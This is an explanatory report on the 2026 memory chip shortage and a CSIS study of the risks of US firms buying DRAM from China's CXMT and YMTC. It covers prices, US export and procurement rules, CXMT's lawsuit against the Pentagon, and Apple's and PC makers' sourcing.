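# The November 2026 CSIS report on the risks of US companies buying Chinese memory chips

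## The memory shortage and the Chinese suppliers

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published Lauryn Williams's report *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* on 19 November 2026. The report is about how a worldwide shortage of memory chips has forced US companies to either buy from Chinese suppliers that Washington treats as security risks or go without enough chips.

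The memory in question is dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which computers, phones, cars and servers use as working memory. It holds the data the processor is using and loses it when the power goes off. For long-term storage, device makers use a different chip, NAND flash, which keeps its data without power. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of DRAM chips stacked and connected so that data moves faster and with less energy. AI companies put these stacks beside the processors in their data centres. Conventional DRAM is unstacked and goes into ordinary devices and servers. PCs and servers use DDR4 and the newer DDR5, while phones mostly use a low-power type, LPDDR.

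Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply most of the world's DRAM, in all these forms.

### Why AI demand leaves less memory for other buyers

HBM and conventional DRAM use the same factory capacity, because every HBM stack consists of DRAM chips. A factory can process a limited number of silicon wafers a month, so when its owner uses more of them for HBM, fewer remain for the chips in laptops and cars.

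The three established makers have had good reason to do this, because HBM has earned them more and its buyers can afford it. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are each spending more than $100 billion on AI infrastructure, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, a July 2026 paper also by Williams. All three acknowledge that they favour HBM. SK Hynix, the main supplier to the AI chip designer Nvidia, has favoured it most, and its profit margins have risen accordingly. By 2027 a single Nvidia processor could carry 384 gigabytes of HBM, as much memory as 24 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

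High prices bring new supply more slowly in memory than in most industries because a memory factory takes years to build. The market research firm Counterpoint expects the main new plants to start production only in 2028, according to ifeng's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

HBM accounts for only part of the shortage, and by late 2026 perhaps the smaller part. According to Counterpoint, HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter, but its share of total DRAM revenue fell because sales of conventional DRAM grew faster. Revenue from DDR memory rose 500% and from LPDDR nearly 400%. Counterpoint attributes this growth to AI data centres, which now need much more conventional memory too. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, put more work on a server's general-purpose processors (CPUs), which use conventional DRAM. Data centres used to install about four AI processors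 for each CPU, but the ratio has narrowed to two to one and is heading towards one to one. Each CPU socket in Nvidia's Vera Rubin server racks comes with 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation.

Laptop makers have fewer conventional chips to buy because factories divert wafers to HBM, and they must compete with cloud companies for the chips that remain. North American cloud companies that already had multi-year supply agreements placed extra orders for server memory modules in the third quarter, and the research firm TrendForce identified those orders as the main reason contract prices rose, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Even a drop in demand elsewhere may not help laptop makers. When some Chinese cloud companies cut their orders for server DRAM, North American buyers took up the volume, according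 to 권's *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (2026).

### The size of the squeeze

The July CSIS paper gives three figures that recur throughout the debate. The established makers control 95% of global supply. Data centres will consume 50% to 70% of all memory chips produced in 2026, "by some estimates". DRAM accounts for up to 30% of the input costs of a smartphone or laptop.

The CSIS figure of 95% for the three largest makers' share of supply looks dated. TrendForce's figures for the third quarter of 2026 give Samsung 37.8% of DRAM revenue, SK Hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, a total of 87.1%. Counterpoint puts the total for the same quarter at 88%. Revenue share and share of supply are different measures, and CSIS does not give a source or date for its figure. But 95% is closer to the three makers' share a year earlier, when China's largest DRAM maker had less of the market. The difference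 matters little to US buyers, because the three are still almost the only suppliers to the US market.

If DRAM makes up 30% of a laptop's input costs, a 10% rise in the price of DRAM raises those costs by 3%. TrendForce expects contract prices for conventional DRAM to rise by 10–15% in the fourth quarter of 2026 alone, which would add 3–4.5% to the laptop's input costs. Thirty percent is the upper end of DRAM's share, so the increase will be smaller for many products.

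Device makers have passed on much of the cost. Dell expected to raise PC prices by 15–20% going into 2026. When Apple raised prices on new products in June, its chief executive, Tim Cook, said the company had tried to shield customers but that "the situation has become unsustainable". The Swedish telecoms company Ericsson has reported higher costs for its base stations. According to CSIS, carmakers face the added problem that they cannot change supplier quickly, because a new chip must first pass qualification, the months of testing that a manufacturer does before it uses a supplier's part.

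Cloud companies, which PC makers have to outbid for memory, are also paying the higher prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that DRAM and NAND flash together would account for 47% of the big cloud providers' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

### What memory costs

Memory makers negotiate bulk contract prices with device and module makers every month or quarter. The average contract price of a standard 8-gigabit (one-gigabyte) DDR4 chip that TrendForce tracks rose from $26 in September 2026 to $27.50 in October, according to 财联社's *10月DRAM价格再创新高* (2026), a Chinese newswire report. Eastmoney's *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026) reported that a DDR5 chip with twice that capacity sold for about $52 in October, up $2 from September and a record for the tenth month in a row. The older chip now costs slightly more per gigabit than the newer one, which is unusual for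 a product being phased out. This fits TrendForce's observation that the three largest makers are dropping older products as they move to more advanced processes.

TrendForce had expected contract prices to be slightly higher in November than in October. On 1 December, Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026) reported that standard PC DRAM prices had risen for an eighth straight month, to another record, though weak demand for PCs had slowed the increase.

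A company without a contract has to buy on the spot market, for immediate delivery, at a much higher price. The same DDR4 chip averaged $42.71 there on 27 November, about 55% above the October contract price, and the DDR5 chip averaged $60.33. Both prices fell just under 1% from the previous session.

Published figures for the overall price rise range from a doubling to a more than ninefold increase, mostly because they use different starting dates and partly because they cover different products. In August, for example, *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (Akhter, 2026) reported that prices for certain DRAM chips had roughly quadrupled since the previous autumn.

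| What the figure measures | Start | End | Price at end, as a multiple of the start | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5 chip, contract price | End of 2025 | October 2026 | More than 2 | Eastmoney |
| Certain DRAM chips | Autumn 2025 | August 2026 | About 4 | Akhter |
| All DRAM, average price per gigabit | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | About 4.5 | Calculated from Counterpoint's figures in ifeng |
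| DDR4 chip, contract price | June 2016 | October 2026 | About 9.5 | 财联社 |

For the third row, Counterpoint found that DRAM revenue rose 369% in a year, to nearly $200 billion for the quarter, while the quantity of memory shipped grew by only about 4%. Almost all of the revenue growth therefore came from higher prices. Dividing 4.69 times the revenue by 1.04 times the volume puts the average price at roughly four and a half times its level a year earlier. The gap between the first two rows also suggests that prices rose very steeply in the last months of 2025, so a comparison that starts in December misses a large part of the increase.

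High prices for conventional DRAM have changed the makers' incentives by greatly narrowing HBM's price advantage, which did much to start the shortage. The October DDR5 price works out at $3.25 per gigabit. TrendForce's 2027 price range for HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, is $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The comparison is rough, since Counterpoint puts the average across all DRAM at only $1.90. The change has not helped PC makers so far, because manufacturers are expanding server memory first and cutting PC memory to do it. TrendForce expects South Korean makers to produce at least 20% less PC DRAM in 2027 than in 2026.

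Forecasters agree that price rises will slow and that prices will stay high. TrendForce expects conventional DRAM prices to rise by 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second, and 0–5% in each of the last two. Compounded, those increases would leave prices 8–31% higher at the end of 2027 than in late 2026. TrendForce says increases are being limited because long-term agreements cap the price of nearly half of what customers buy, and because PC and phone makers can't absorb much more.

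Forecasts agree less about volume. TrendForce expects shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% over the next two to three quarters. These forecasts cannot both be true of the whole market, but they could both be true if the makers ship more in total and much less to customers without long-term agreements. Some of the makers' own disclosures support this explanation. SK Hynix said in October that, counting agreements still under negotiation, it had in effect sold all its DRAM and HBM output through 2029. Samsung expects the shortage to last through 2028. Smaller US electronics companies that have not already secured their supply are therefore in a much worse position than the market averages suggest, and they have the most reason to look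 for another supplier.

### CXMT and YMTC

There are few other suppliers. Three Taiwanese companies, Nanya, Winbond and PSMC, make older types of DRAM and are growing fast, but their combined revenue in the third quarter was about $5.9 billion, or 3% of the market. The only larger alternative supplier is a Chinese company.

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest DRAM maker and the fourth-largest in the world. Its share of global DRAM revenue was 9% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5% a year earlier, according to Counterpoint data reported by 박 (2026) in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. The share had been 10% in the second quarter, and Counterpoint thinks it may fall further as competitors ship more of the expensive HBM4. Such a fall would reflect competitors' sales of higher-priced chips, not a drop in the number of chips CXMT sells. No Chinese maker yet produces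 HBM in volume, according to Downing (2026) in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*. The lack of Chinese HBM hardly matters to a US company that needs chips for laptops or phones, because it is short of conventional DRAM.

The shortage has made CXMT very profitable. Its third-quarter revenue was 118.7 billion yuan, more than seven times that of a year earlier, and its gross margin was 89.5%, meaning that production costs were only about a tenth of revenue. It would be hard to earn that margin while selling far below the world price, so buyers may be able to get chips from CXMT that they could not get elsewhere, but probably not cheaply.

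Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) is China's largest maker of NAND flash. In the second quarter of 2026 it accounted for 14% of worldwide NAND flash shipments, third behind Samsung (25%) and SK Hynix (22%). It also sells storage drives to consumers under its own brand. YMTC and CXMT both started in 2016 with money from Chinese state investors, YMTC in Wuhan and CXMT in Hefei. The Pentagon lists both among the companies it judges to have links to China's military.

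Their best-documented customers are Chinese. CXMT supplies Huawei, the telecoms and electronics company, and in June *Chinese memory brands ditch Samsung and Micron* (Liu, 2026) reported that some Chinese memory module makers were switching to CXMT and YMTC chips. US companies' use of Chinese memory is less clear. Liu's headline described HP, Dell and the PC parts brand Corsair as "already adopting" Chinese DDR5 chips, but two months later Akhter described Dell, HP and Apple as still evaluating CXMT's memory. The two accounts may concern different products, since a company can use a chip in one model while testing it for others. Ray Wang, an analyst at the consultancy SemiAnalysis, told The Wire China's *Amid a Global Memory Chip Supply Crunch, Is China the Answer?* (2026) in May that interest was growing, but he expected geopolitics to make US companies hesitate.

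Of the two suppliers, CXMT matters more to the choice that Williams examines, because the NAND market has begun to ease. The contract price of the flash chips in memory cards and USB sticks fell in November for the first time in 23 months, TrendForce expects overall NAND contract prices to slip by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, and YMTC has become more flexible in price talks, as 권 reported. A US company that wants storage chips can reasonably wait for lower prices, but one that needs DRAM has no prospect of them in 2027.

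## What the CSIS report says

According to the published summary of Williams's November report, US companies that want conventional DRAM "must weigh short-term needs against longer-term considerations". This account of the November report is based only on that summary, and the arguments below come from Williams's July paper.

The November report has a narrower subject than Williams's July survey of the whole shortage, which discussed Chinese chips as one of several possible remedies. According to its title, the November report evaluates the risks of those chips, and its summary treats whether to buy them as a decision for companies. CSIS also scheduled a discussion for the following day, *Understanding the Memory Chip Crunch & the Way Ahead*, on the causes of the shortage, its effects on the technology industry and possible solutions.

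### What Williams argued in July

By July, nine industry associations had written to the Treasury and Commerce secretaries about the shortage. According to CSIS, they asked for more memory production in the US and allied countries, trade deals to make supply chains more resilient, and a share of existing output for consumer-facing companies. They also asked the government to re-examine funding under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises US chip factories, and to address regulations that limit global supply.

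Apple was the most visible advocate of buying Chinese memory. It argued that doing so could ease shortages in the short term for makers of nonsensitive consumer electronics. Lawmakers indicated that other, unnamed US technology companies were exploring the same option.

One proposal would confine Chinese chips to products sold in China. A phone maker could put CXMT memory in phones for Chinese customers and use the Samsung or Micron chips this freed up for phones sold in the US. This could free up only as much memory as the company uses in products it sells in China. The restriction would keep Chinese chips out of devices sold in the US, which addresses much of the cybersecurity concern, but CXMT would still gain a major customer.

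Williams neither endorsed nor rejected these ideas. She wrote that experts saw a need for substantial further analysis of the economic and security trade-offs, including the effect on technological competition with China. She did not name the experts or estimate how much memory the proposals would free up.

The three established makers opposed both federal intervention in the shortage and opening the market to Chinese suppliers. They argued that government action on prices or production could "distort" the market and make matters worse. They have a commercial interest in this position, since the shortage has raised their profits.

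Williams's own conclusions were mostly about US dependence on so few suppliers. Micron makes less than 2% of its memory in the US, and federal subsidies are meant to help raise that share to 10% over the next decade. She expected this investment to make the US more resilient eventually, but not to relieve the current shortage. She thought the domestic economy would probably suffer most in the meantime, and that smaller companies, universities and even governments would fall further behind the largest technology companies in access to computing power.

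### The author and CSIS's funding

Williams is deputy director of CSIS's Strategic Technologies Program. Until January 2025 she was chief of staff to the Pentagon official responsible for industrial base policy, according to her CSIS staff profile, *Lauryn Williams*. Before that, she worked on cybersecurity strategy at the White House and on export controls at the Department of Energy.

CSIS is a nonprofit that takes money from companies on several sides of this dispute. CSIS's *Our Donors* covers gifts of $5,000 or more in the year to September 2025. According to the corporate list, *Corporations*, Amazon and the chip designer Qualcomm each gave at least $250,000, while Samsung and SK Americas, part of the group that owns SK Hynix, each gave $100,000–$249,999. Nvidia gave $50,000–$99,999 and Apple gave $5,000–$49,999. The list does not include Micron, CXMT or YMTC. The US and South Korean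 governments each gave at least $250,000, according to CSIS's *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government*.

These lists do not show whether any donor paid for the work on memory chips. CSIS says in *Financial Information* that it discloses support for specific projects on their publication and event pages. It says in *Ethics & Accountability* that it does not lobby or represent outside interests.

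## What US rules allow a company to buy

A US company may buy memory chips from CXMT or YMTC and sell them to the public inside a phone or laptop. The rules that affect the two makers restrict what the US government buys and what anyone sends to Chinese chipmakers, rather than ordinary commercial purchases. A company faces legal problems mainly when it sells the same product to federal agencies or gives its Chinese supplier technical help.

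Two of the four rules below are export controls. They belong to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department enforces.

| Rule | Who must comply | What it restricts | Maker affected | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Anyone exporting items that the EAR cover | Sending those items to a listed company without a licence | YMTC | December 2022 (for YMTC) |
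| EAR 744.23 | The same exporters | Sending items for chip production at an advanced Chinese plant without a licence | Depends on the plant | October 2022 |
| 1260H List | The Pentagon | Contracts with listed companies and, later, purchases of their products through others | Both | 30 June 2026 and 30 June 2027 |
| Section 5949 | Federal agencies and their contractors | Federal purchases of electronics that contain the makers' chips | Both | 23 December 2027 |

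### Export controls

Export controls restrict what a company sells or sends to a Chinese chipmaker, such as machines, software and technical data, but not the finished chips it buys from that chipmaker. A US company that orders a catalogue part from YMTC sends YMTC only an order and a payment.

YMTC is on the Entity List, so anyone sending it an item covered by the EAR needs a licence. Items include information as well as equipment. A circuit drawing can count, and so can an engineer's explanation over the phone of why a chip failed a test. Published information falls outside the regulations, so a standard part is much simpler to buy than a customised one, because the maker already has the industry's public specification and needs no design data from the customer.

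CXMT was not on the Entity List in November 2026, when senators last pressed for its addition. A customer can therefore send it ordinary technical data without a licence unless another control applies. EAR 744.23 is the most likely to apply. It requires a licence to send any item covered by the EAR if the exporter knows the item will help to develop or produce chips at a Chinese plant that makes "advanced-node" chips, whoever owns the plant.

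The Commerce Department last revised the memory part of that definition in December 2024. NAND flash counts as advanced if it has 128 or more layers. DRAM counts if it meets any one of these conditions:

- each memory cell covers less than 0.0019 square micrometres
- the chip stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre
- the chip has more than 3,000 vertical connections running through it, as the chips in an HBM stack do.

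YMTC's recent flash has more than 200 layers, so the plants that make it clearly meet the definition. CXMT's status is less clear because it depends on the process each plant uses, which a customer would have to establish before sending anything useful for production. If the customer can't find out, it still needs a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology on the Commerce Department's control list.

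### The 1260H List

Congress requires the Pentagon to publish its list of "Chinese military companies" at least once a year until the end of 2030, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026). The Pentagon added YMTC to the list in January 2024 and CXMT in January 2025. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *New Year, Updated List* describes the list as primarily a "name and shame" measure with secondary effects on government contracting. A private company can still buy from a listed maker, according to The Next Web's *Chinese memory maker CXMT sues Pentagon to get off US list*.

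A separate law, section 805 of the defence act for fiscal year 2024, restricts contracting. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been unable to sign new contracts with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it also may not buy their products through a third party. The law exempts components, so a CXMT chip inside an American laptop does not disqualify the laptop. A storage drive sold under YMTC's own brand is a finished product, so it is not exempt.

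On 13 February 2026 the Pentagon posted an updated version of the list that left out both makers, then withdrew it within hours without a public explanation, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The version that the Pentagon released on 8 June includes both.

Commentators disagree about whether CXMT and YMTC ever came off the 1260H list. WilmerHale says in *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) that they "remain" on the active list. Sobolik welcomes their "re-addition" in *Trump administration strikes big blow*, an article published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. WilmerHale's wording fits the events better, because the Pentagon withdrew the February notice on the day it appeared. The distinction has some legal importance because CXMT has made the February reversal part of its case against the Pentagon.

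### CXMT's lawsuit

CXMT sued on 28 August 2026 in the federal district court in Washington to be removed from the list. The defendants are the Defense Department, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and two of his senior officials, Pan and Dey reported for Reuters. The Pentagon told Reuters that it does not comment on litigation, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026).

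CXMT argues that the designation was arbitrary, lacked evidence and violated its right to due process. It says it spent more than a year giving the Pentagon information to rebut the listing. According to The Standard's *Chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over Chinese military company designation*, CXMT also alleges that the Pentagon never adequately explained why it announced the company's removal in February and then changed its mind. That last argument is stronger if the court treats the February notice as a decision. The Pentagon could answer that the notice was a draft posted by mistake, though it has not said so publicly.

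CXMT also argues that its chips follow a civilian specification from JEDEC, the industry's standards body, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting*. That is a reasonable point about the product, but the listing concerns the company's connections. In *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026), Mark Shi, a compliance lawyer in Shanghai, said he expects the case to test whether broad ties to China's industry ministry or its state-asset regulator are enough to make a company "military-linked".

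Shi thinks that recent rulings involving the sensor maker Hesai, the drone maker DJI and the biotech company WuXi AppTec show that judges are willing to examine the government's evidence and grant interim relief. District judges still upheld the listings of both Hesai and DJI in 2025. The phone maker Xiaomi secured its removal from an earlier version of the list in 2021.

YMTC filed its own suit in December 2025. It too denies any ties to the Chinese military, Scarcella reported for Reuters. No ruling in CXMT's case had been reported by early December 2026.

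A win would make CXMT a less embarrassing supplier for US companies and let the Pentagon contract with it directly again, but it would not allow CXMT chips back into federal laptops. Congress named CXMT in Section 5949 itself, and that ban does not depend on the 1260H List.

### Section 5949 and the proposed purchasing rule

Section 5949 is the rule that most affects ordinary device makers, because it covers chips inside other companies' products. Congress passed it in December 2022 and gave industry five years to prepare. From 23 December 2027, federal agencies may not buy electronic products or services that include chips from CXMT, YMTC or the Chinese processor maker SMIC. The ban also covers the three companies' subsidiaries, affiliates and successors, and the Commerce and Defense secretaries can add other makers with links to the Chinese government.

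For critical systems, an agency also may not buy a product that *uses* another product containing a banned chip. For example, an agency could not buy a drone ground station that has no banned chips itself if the drone it controls has one.

The FAR Council, which writes the government's purchasing rules, set out the details of the ban in a proposal published on 17 February, *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026). It took comments until 20 April. The law itself sets the ban's starting date, so a delay in finishing the rule would not necessarily postpone the ban.

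Under the proposal, a company bidding for a federal contract would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into where its chips come from. It could search suppliers' websites, use supply-chain tracing tools or ask the suppliers. It would then certify that its products contain none of the banned chips, or disclose any that do. Prime contractors would pass the same terms on to subcontractors that supply electronics.

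A contractor that later found or suspected a banned chip would have to report it in writing within 72 hours. The law allows up to 60 days, but the council chose the shorter limit because it wants agencies to learn of a possible security risk quickly and because rules on cyber incidents have similar deadlines. Companies that report on time would not face civil liability over a product that someone else made. To get the same protection for their own products, they would also have to show a documented effort to find and remove the chips.

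The proposal has no minimum purchase size. It covers off-the-shelf goods and even "micro-purchases", the small orders that agencies place with little paperwork. The council could have exempted these but decided that agencies buy too much critical equipment this way. It does make several exceptions:

- Agencies may keep equipment they already have, and may go on buying spare parts with banned chips for equipment acquired before 23 December 2027.
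- Commercial products with no alternative source are exempt until 23 December 2028.
- Most commercial services are exempt, such as hotel rooms, but IT and telecoms services are not.
- If the government adds a new chipmaker to the ban after awarding a contract, the contract is exempt unless the parties modify it to include that maker's chips.

The one-year exception for products without an alternative source probably would not help a laptop maker in a shortage. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all make equivalents of CXMT's standard parts, so an alternative source exists even when their parts are sold out or very expensive.

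A waiver is more promising. The head of an agency could grant one for up to two years at a time, after finding that no compliant product was available when needed at US market prices or at a price that was not prohibitive. The agency head would also have to find that the waiver was unlikely to compromise critical national security interests. The shortage makes the finding on price and availability easier to reach. But the agency would decide, so a manufacturer could hardly plan a product around getting a waiver. The council treats exceptions and waivers as temporary, calling them "a bridge to near-term compliance".

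Section 5949 imposes no blanket prohibition on contractors' own use of banned chips, according to National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips*. A company could sell compliant computers to the government while its accountants used laptops with CXMT memory.

### How the rules apply to a laptop maker

Suppose a US laptop maker cannot get enough DDR5 from its usual suppliers and turns to CXMT for a standard part.

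A US company may buy CXMT memory chips for laptops it sells in China because CXMT is not on the Entity List, the chips follow a public specification and no federal agency is involved. During qualification, telling CXMT that a batch failed is unlikely to cause difficulty, but sending it an engineering analysis of how to change its production process could require a licence under EAR 744.23 if the chips come from an advanced plant.

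**Laptops sold to US consumers.** The answer is the same, because none of the four rules distinguishes between laptops sold in the US and those sold in China. Williams's July paper proposes limiting Chinese chips to products sold in China, but that would be a voluntary or political limit, stricter than the law. Companies still have reasons to be cautious. Apple asked the Trump administration to approve purchases from CXMT (황, 2026, *美의회, CXMT 국가안보 조사 추진*), although none of these rules requires a buyer to get approval.

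Until 23 December 2027, any federal agency may buy a laptop with a CXMT chip in it. That includes the Pentagon, because of the exemption for components. After that date, no agency may buy one unless an exception or waiver applies. The deadline applies to the date of purchase, regardless of when the laptop was built, so a model that goes on sale in early 2027 could become ineligible while it is still being sold. Agencies also may not extend or renew existing contracts for such laptops after the deadline.

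The company could keep CXMT chips out of every laptop of that model, or build a separate version for government. A separate version would require good records of which chips are in which laptops, because laptop makers often use memory from several suppliers in the same model. Because the ban covers micro-purchases, the company would also have to consider government offices that buy a few laptops from a retailer.

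**A customised part from YMTC.** Suppose the company asks YMTC to make a storage chip designed for its laptop. It can still legally buy the finished chip. But YMTC would need drawings, performance requirements and answers to its engineers' questions, and the company must get a licence before sending any technical data that the EAR cover. It would need the licence even if it sold the laptops only in China, because the requirement depends on who receives the data. It would also need one to send US-origin data through a foreign subsidiary. It would not need a licence if it bought a YMTC part from the catalogue and sent no controlled data.

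A customised DRAM chip from CXMT would be easier to arrange as long as CXMT stays off the Entity List, but the laptop maker would still have to check the plant under EAR 744.23.

### The delay in listing CXMT

Lawmakers have wanted CXMT on the Entity List for some time. In a May 2025 letter, Senator Schumer's office (2025) called the listing "long overdue", mainly because of CXMT's progress with HBM. The letter cited plans to start producing a generation called HBM3 by early 2026. That schedule seems to have slipped, since no Chinese maker yet produces HBM in volume, but CXMT has since become a much larger supplier of conventional DRAM.

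The requests continued in July 2026, when lawmakers asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to list CXMT and keep Chinese memory out of the US (Shilov, 2026, *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China*). On 12 November, Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged Lutnick to bar CXMT from the US market and deny it American technology (Reuters, 2026, *Republican senator urges ban on Chinese chipmaker CXMT from US market*).

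Cotton's two requests would need different legal tools. An Entity List entry would deny CXMT American technology, but customers could still buy its chips. The laptop maker in the example could keep using its standard CXMT part, but its engineers would be much less free to help CXMT solve problems with it. CXMT might also have fewer chips to sell over time if it could not repair or replace its American equipment.

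Barring CXMT from the US market would require a separate Commerce Department power, based on a 2019 executive order, to prohibit transactions in information technology from foreign adversaries. The department used that power in 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. A similar order against CXMT could stop the consumer sales that are legal today.

### The annual defence bill

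Congress may tighten the export rules sooner. Each year it passes a National Defense Authorization Act, a bill so sure to pass that lawmakers attach unrelated measures to it. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026) named the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act as likely additions to the Senate version. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' texts in October, after the House had passed its bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another.

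On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the chip measures to the final bill. Politico called this "a significant endorsement", according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills, and that congressional leaders expected to release the text within days. These appear to be the same three bills as in July, but the wording could still change.

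The MATCH Act matters most for memory. The March draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) names CXMT and YMTC. It would stop them from importing important chipmaking tools and from getting those tools serviced, as CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explained in April. *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that an amendment has since narrowed the country-wide ban on tool exports to immersion lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with deep ultraviolet light. The original ban also covered cryogenic etching tools. The amended bill still puts all plants belonging to CXMT, YMTC and three other Chinese companies under special restrictions.

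Like the Entity List, the MATCH Act would restrict sales to CXMT but leave purchases from it legal. The Act would affect US buyers by limiting CXMT's supply, because the company would struggle to expand without new tools or servicing.

The defence bill may also affect purchases more directly. In July, lawmakers were considering a provision for a formal national security investigation of CXMT but had not settled its scope, according to 황. The House version contains a new ban on buying Chinese chips made from silicon carbide, a material used mostly in power electronics. Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) describes the ban as a limit on the Pentagon's purchases of non-commercial chips, so it would not affect memory in consumer laptops.

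## The case for buying Chinese memory within limits

Most people who want US companies to buy Chinese memory accept some limit on its use. They usually propose keeping the chips out of products sold in the United States, and the PC makers that already use them have done this without any rule requiring it.

### Purchases, tests and rumours

HP, Asus and Acer finished qualifying CXMT's DRAM around the middle of 2026 and began putting small amounts in a few notebook models, none sold in the US. Nikkei Asia reported this in August, according to TechRadar's *Global memory shortage forces top PC makers like HP and Asus*. These are the best-documented purchases by large non-Chinese brands, but the evidence is a single report based on unnamed industry sources. Semafor's *Major PC makers turn to China’s CXMT amid memory shortage* (2026) repeats the Nikkei report without independently confirming it.

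Early in the year HP and Dell began testing CXMT's chips themselves, while Acer and Asus asked the Chinese contractors that assemble their computers to find Chinese memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading PC manufacturers considering using Chinese memory chips, report claims*. Dell has apparently not gone beyond testing. No report since Akhter's in August describes a purchase.

PC makers are buying from CXMT mainly to have a fallback, and they have kept their orders small partly because they are afraid of their main suppliers. "We dare not source too much from CXMT at this moment," an executive at one PC company told Nikkei. CXMT's chips cost no less than Samsung's, and customers could not book them beyond the current quarter. A supply chain manager who works with HP and Asus said the companies did not want to neglect a potentially important source while the market was so tight.

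The Wire China reported that only 3% of CXMT's 2025 revenue came from outside China and Hong Kong. The other 97% may include chips that went into foreign brands' computers at Chinese factories.

Apple has tested CXMT's memory but has not announced a purchase. In late June, *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that Apple was asking the US government to approve purchases. Apple also wanted guarantees that CXMT would not go on the Entity List. A listing could disrupt Apple engineers' work with CXMT after months of qualifying its memory.

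By early July, Apple was testing CXMT's memory chips for devices sold in China and lobbying to use them more widely, according to *Apple starts testing China's CXMT memory chips* (Constantin, 2026). *Apple, Micron's clash over CXMT puts White House in the middle* (Hess, 2026) said Apple's request covered all devices sold outside the US and that Micron was lobbying against it. In August, *Apple reportedly testing Chinese-made memory chips for iPhones, MacBooks amid global shortage* (Revell, 2026) said Apple needed White House approval. No rule requires that approval, so Apple was more likely seeking political protection.

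Apple sought support for its plan to buy Chinese memory chips from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials, according to an article reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). But on 30 July a bipartisan group of senators asked Apple to rule out CXMT and YMTC memory by 21 August, even in products made and sold only in China, according to another article on the office's site (2026). In mid-August Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of Apple's plan that the administration was "not in favor of that", as iClarified's *Commerce Secretary Opposes Apple's Chinese Memory Chip Plan* (2026) reported.

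Days later, however, the website Wccftech reported a rumour that the administration would let Apple buy from CXMT and YMTC for products sold in China, once President Xi had visited the US in September. Evans (2026) pointed out in *US may give go-ahead for Apple to use CXMT, YMTC memory* that the story relied heavily on a single social media post.

In an interview published on 15 October, Apple's new chief executive, John Ternus, was asked about Congress's security concerns. He said the memory shortage was clearly a crisis and Apple had to consider every option, according to 박 (2026) in *애플 터너스 "메모리 공급난은 위기…모든 선택지 검토*. By early December, neither Apple nor the administration had announced an approval or a purchase.

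### ChinaTalk's argument

*Should the US Buy from CXMT?*, an essay in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, makes the case in detail. The writer, who signs as Aqib, begins with competition. Opening the US market to CXMT could add over 25% to the supply of conventional DRAM, by a calculation that Aqib calls naive. But orders from Chinese customers such as Xiaomi, Lenovo and Alibaba Cloud already take up CXMT's production capacity, so Aqib expects US companies to get few chips, probably only for products sold in China.

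Aqib therefore expects the benefit to come mainly from bargaining. A company that has qualified CXMT's chips can threaten to switch to them, and the established makers may accept lower margins to keep its business. According to the essay, those makers have moved to contracts that let them adjust the price after delivery, and competition from CXMT might push them back towards fixed prices. Aqib roughly estimates that price increases could be 5–15% smaller.

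The PC makers' experience suggests that this threat is currently weak. The executive who spoke to Nikkei worried about angering the established makers, so those makers seem to have the leverage. SK Hynix would lose little if a customer left, because its output is in effect sold for years ahead. Long-term agreements already cap many DRAM prices, so some of the change Aqib hoped for has happened without CXMT's help.

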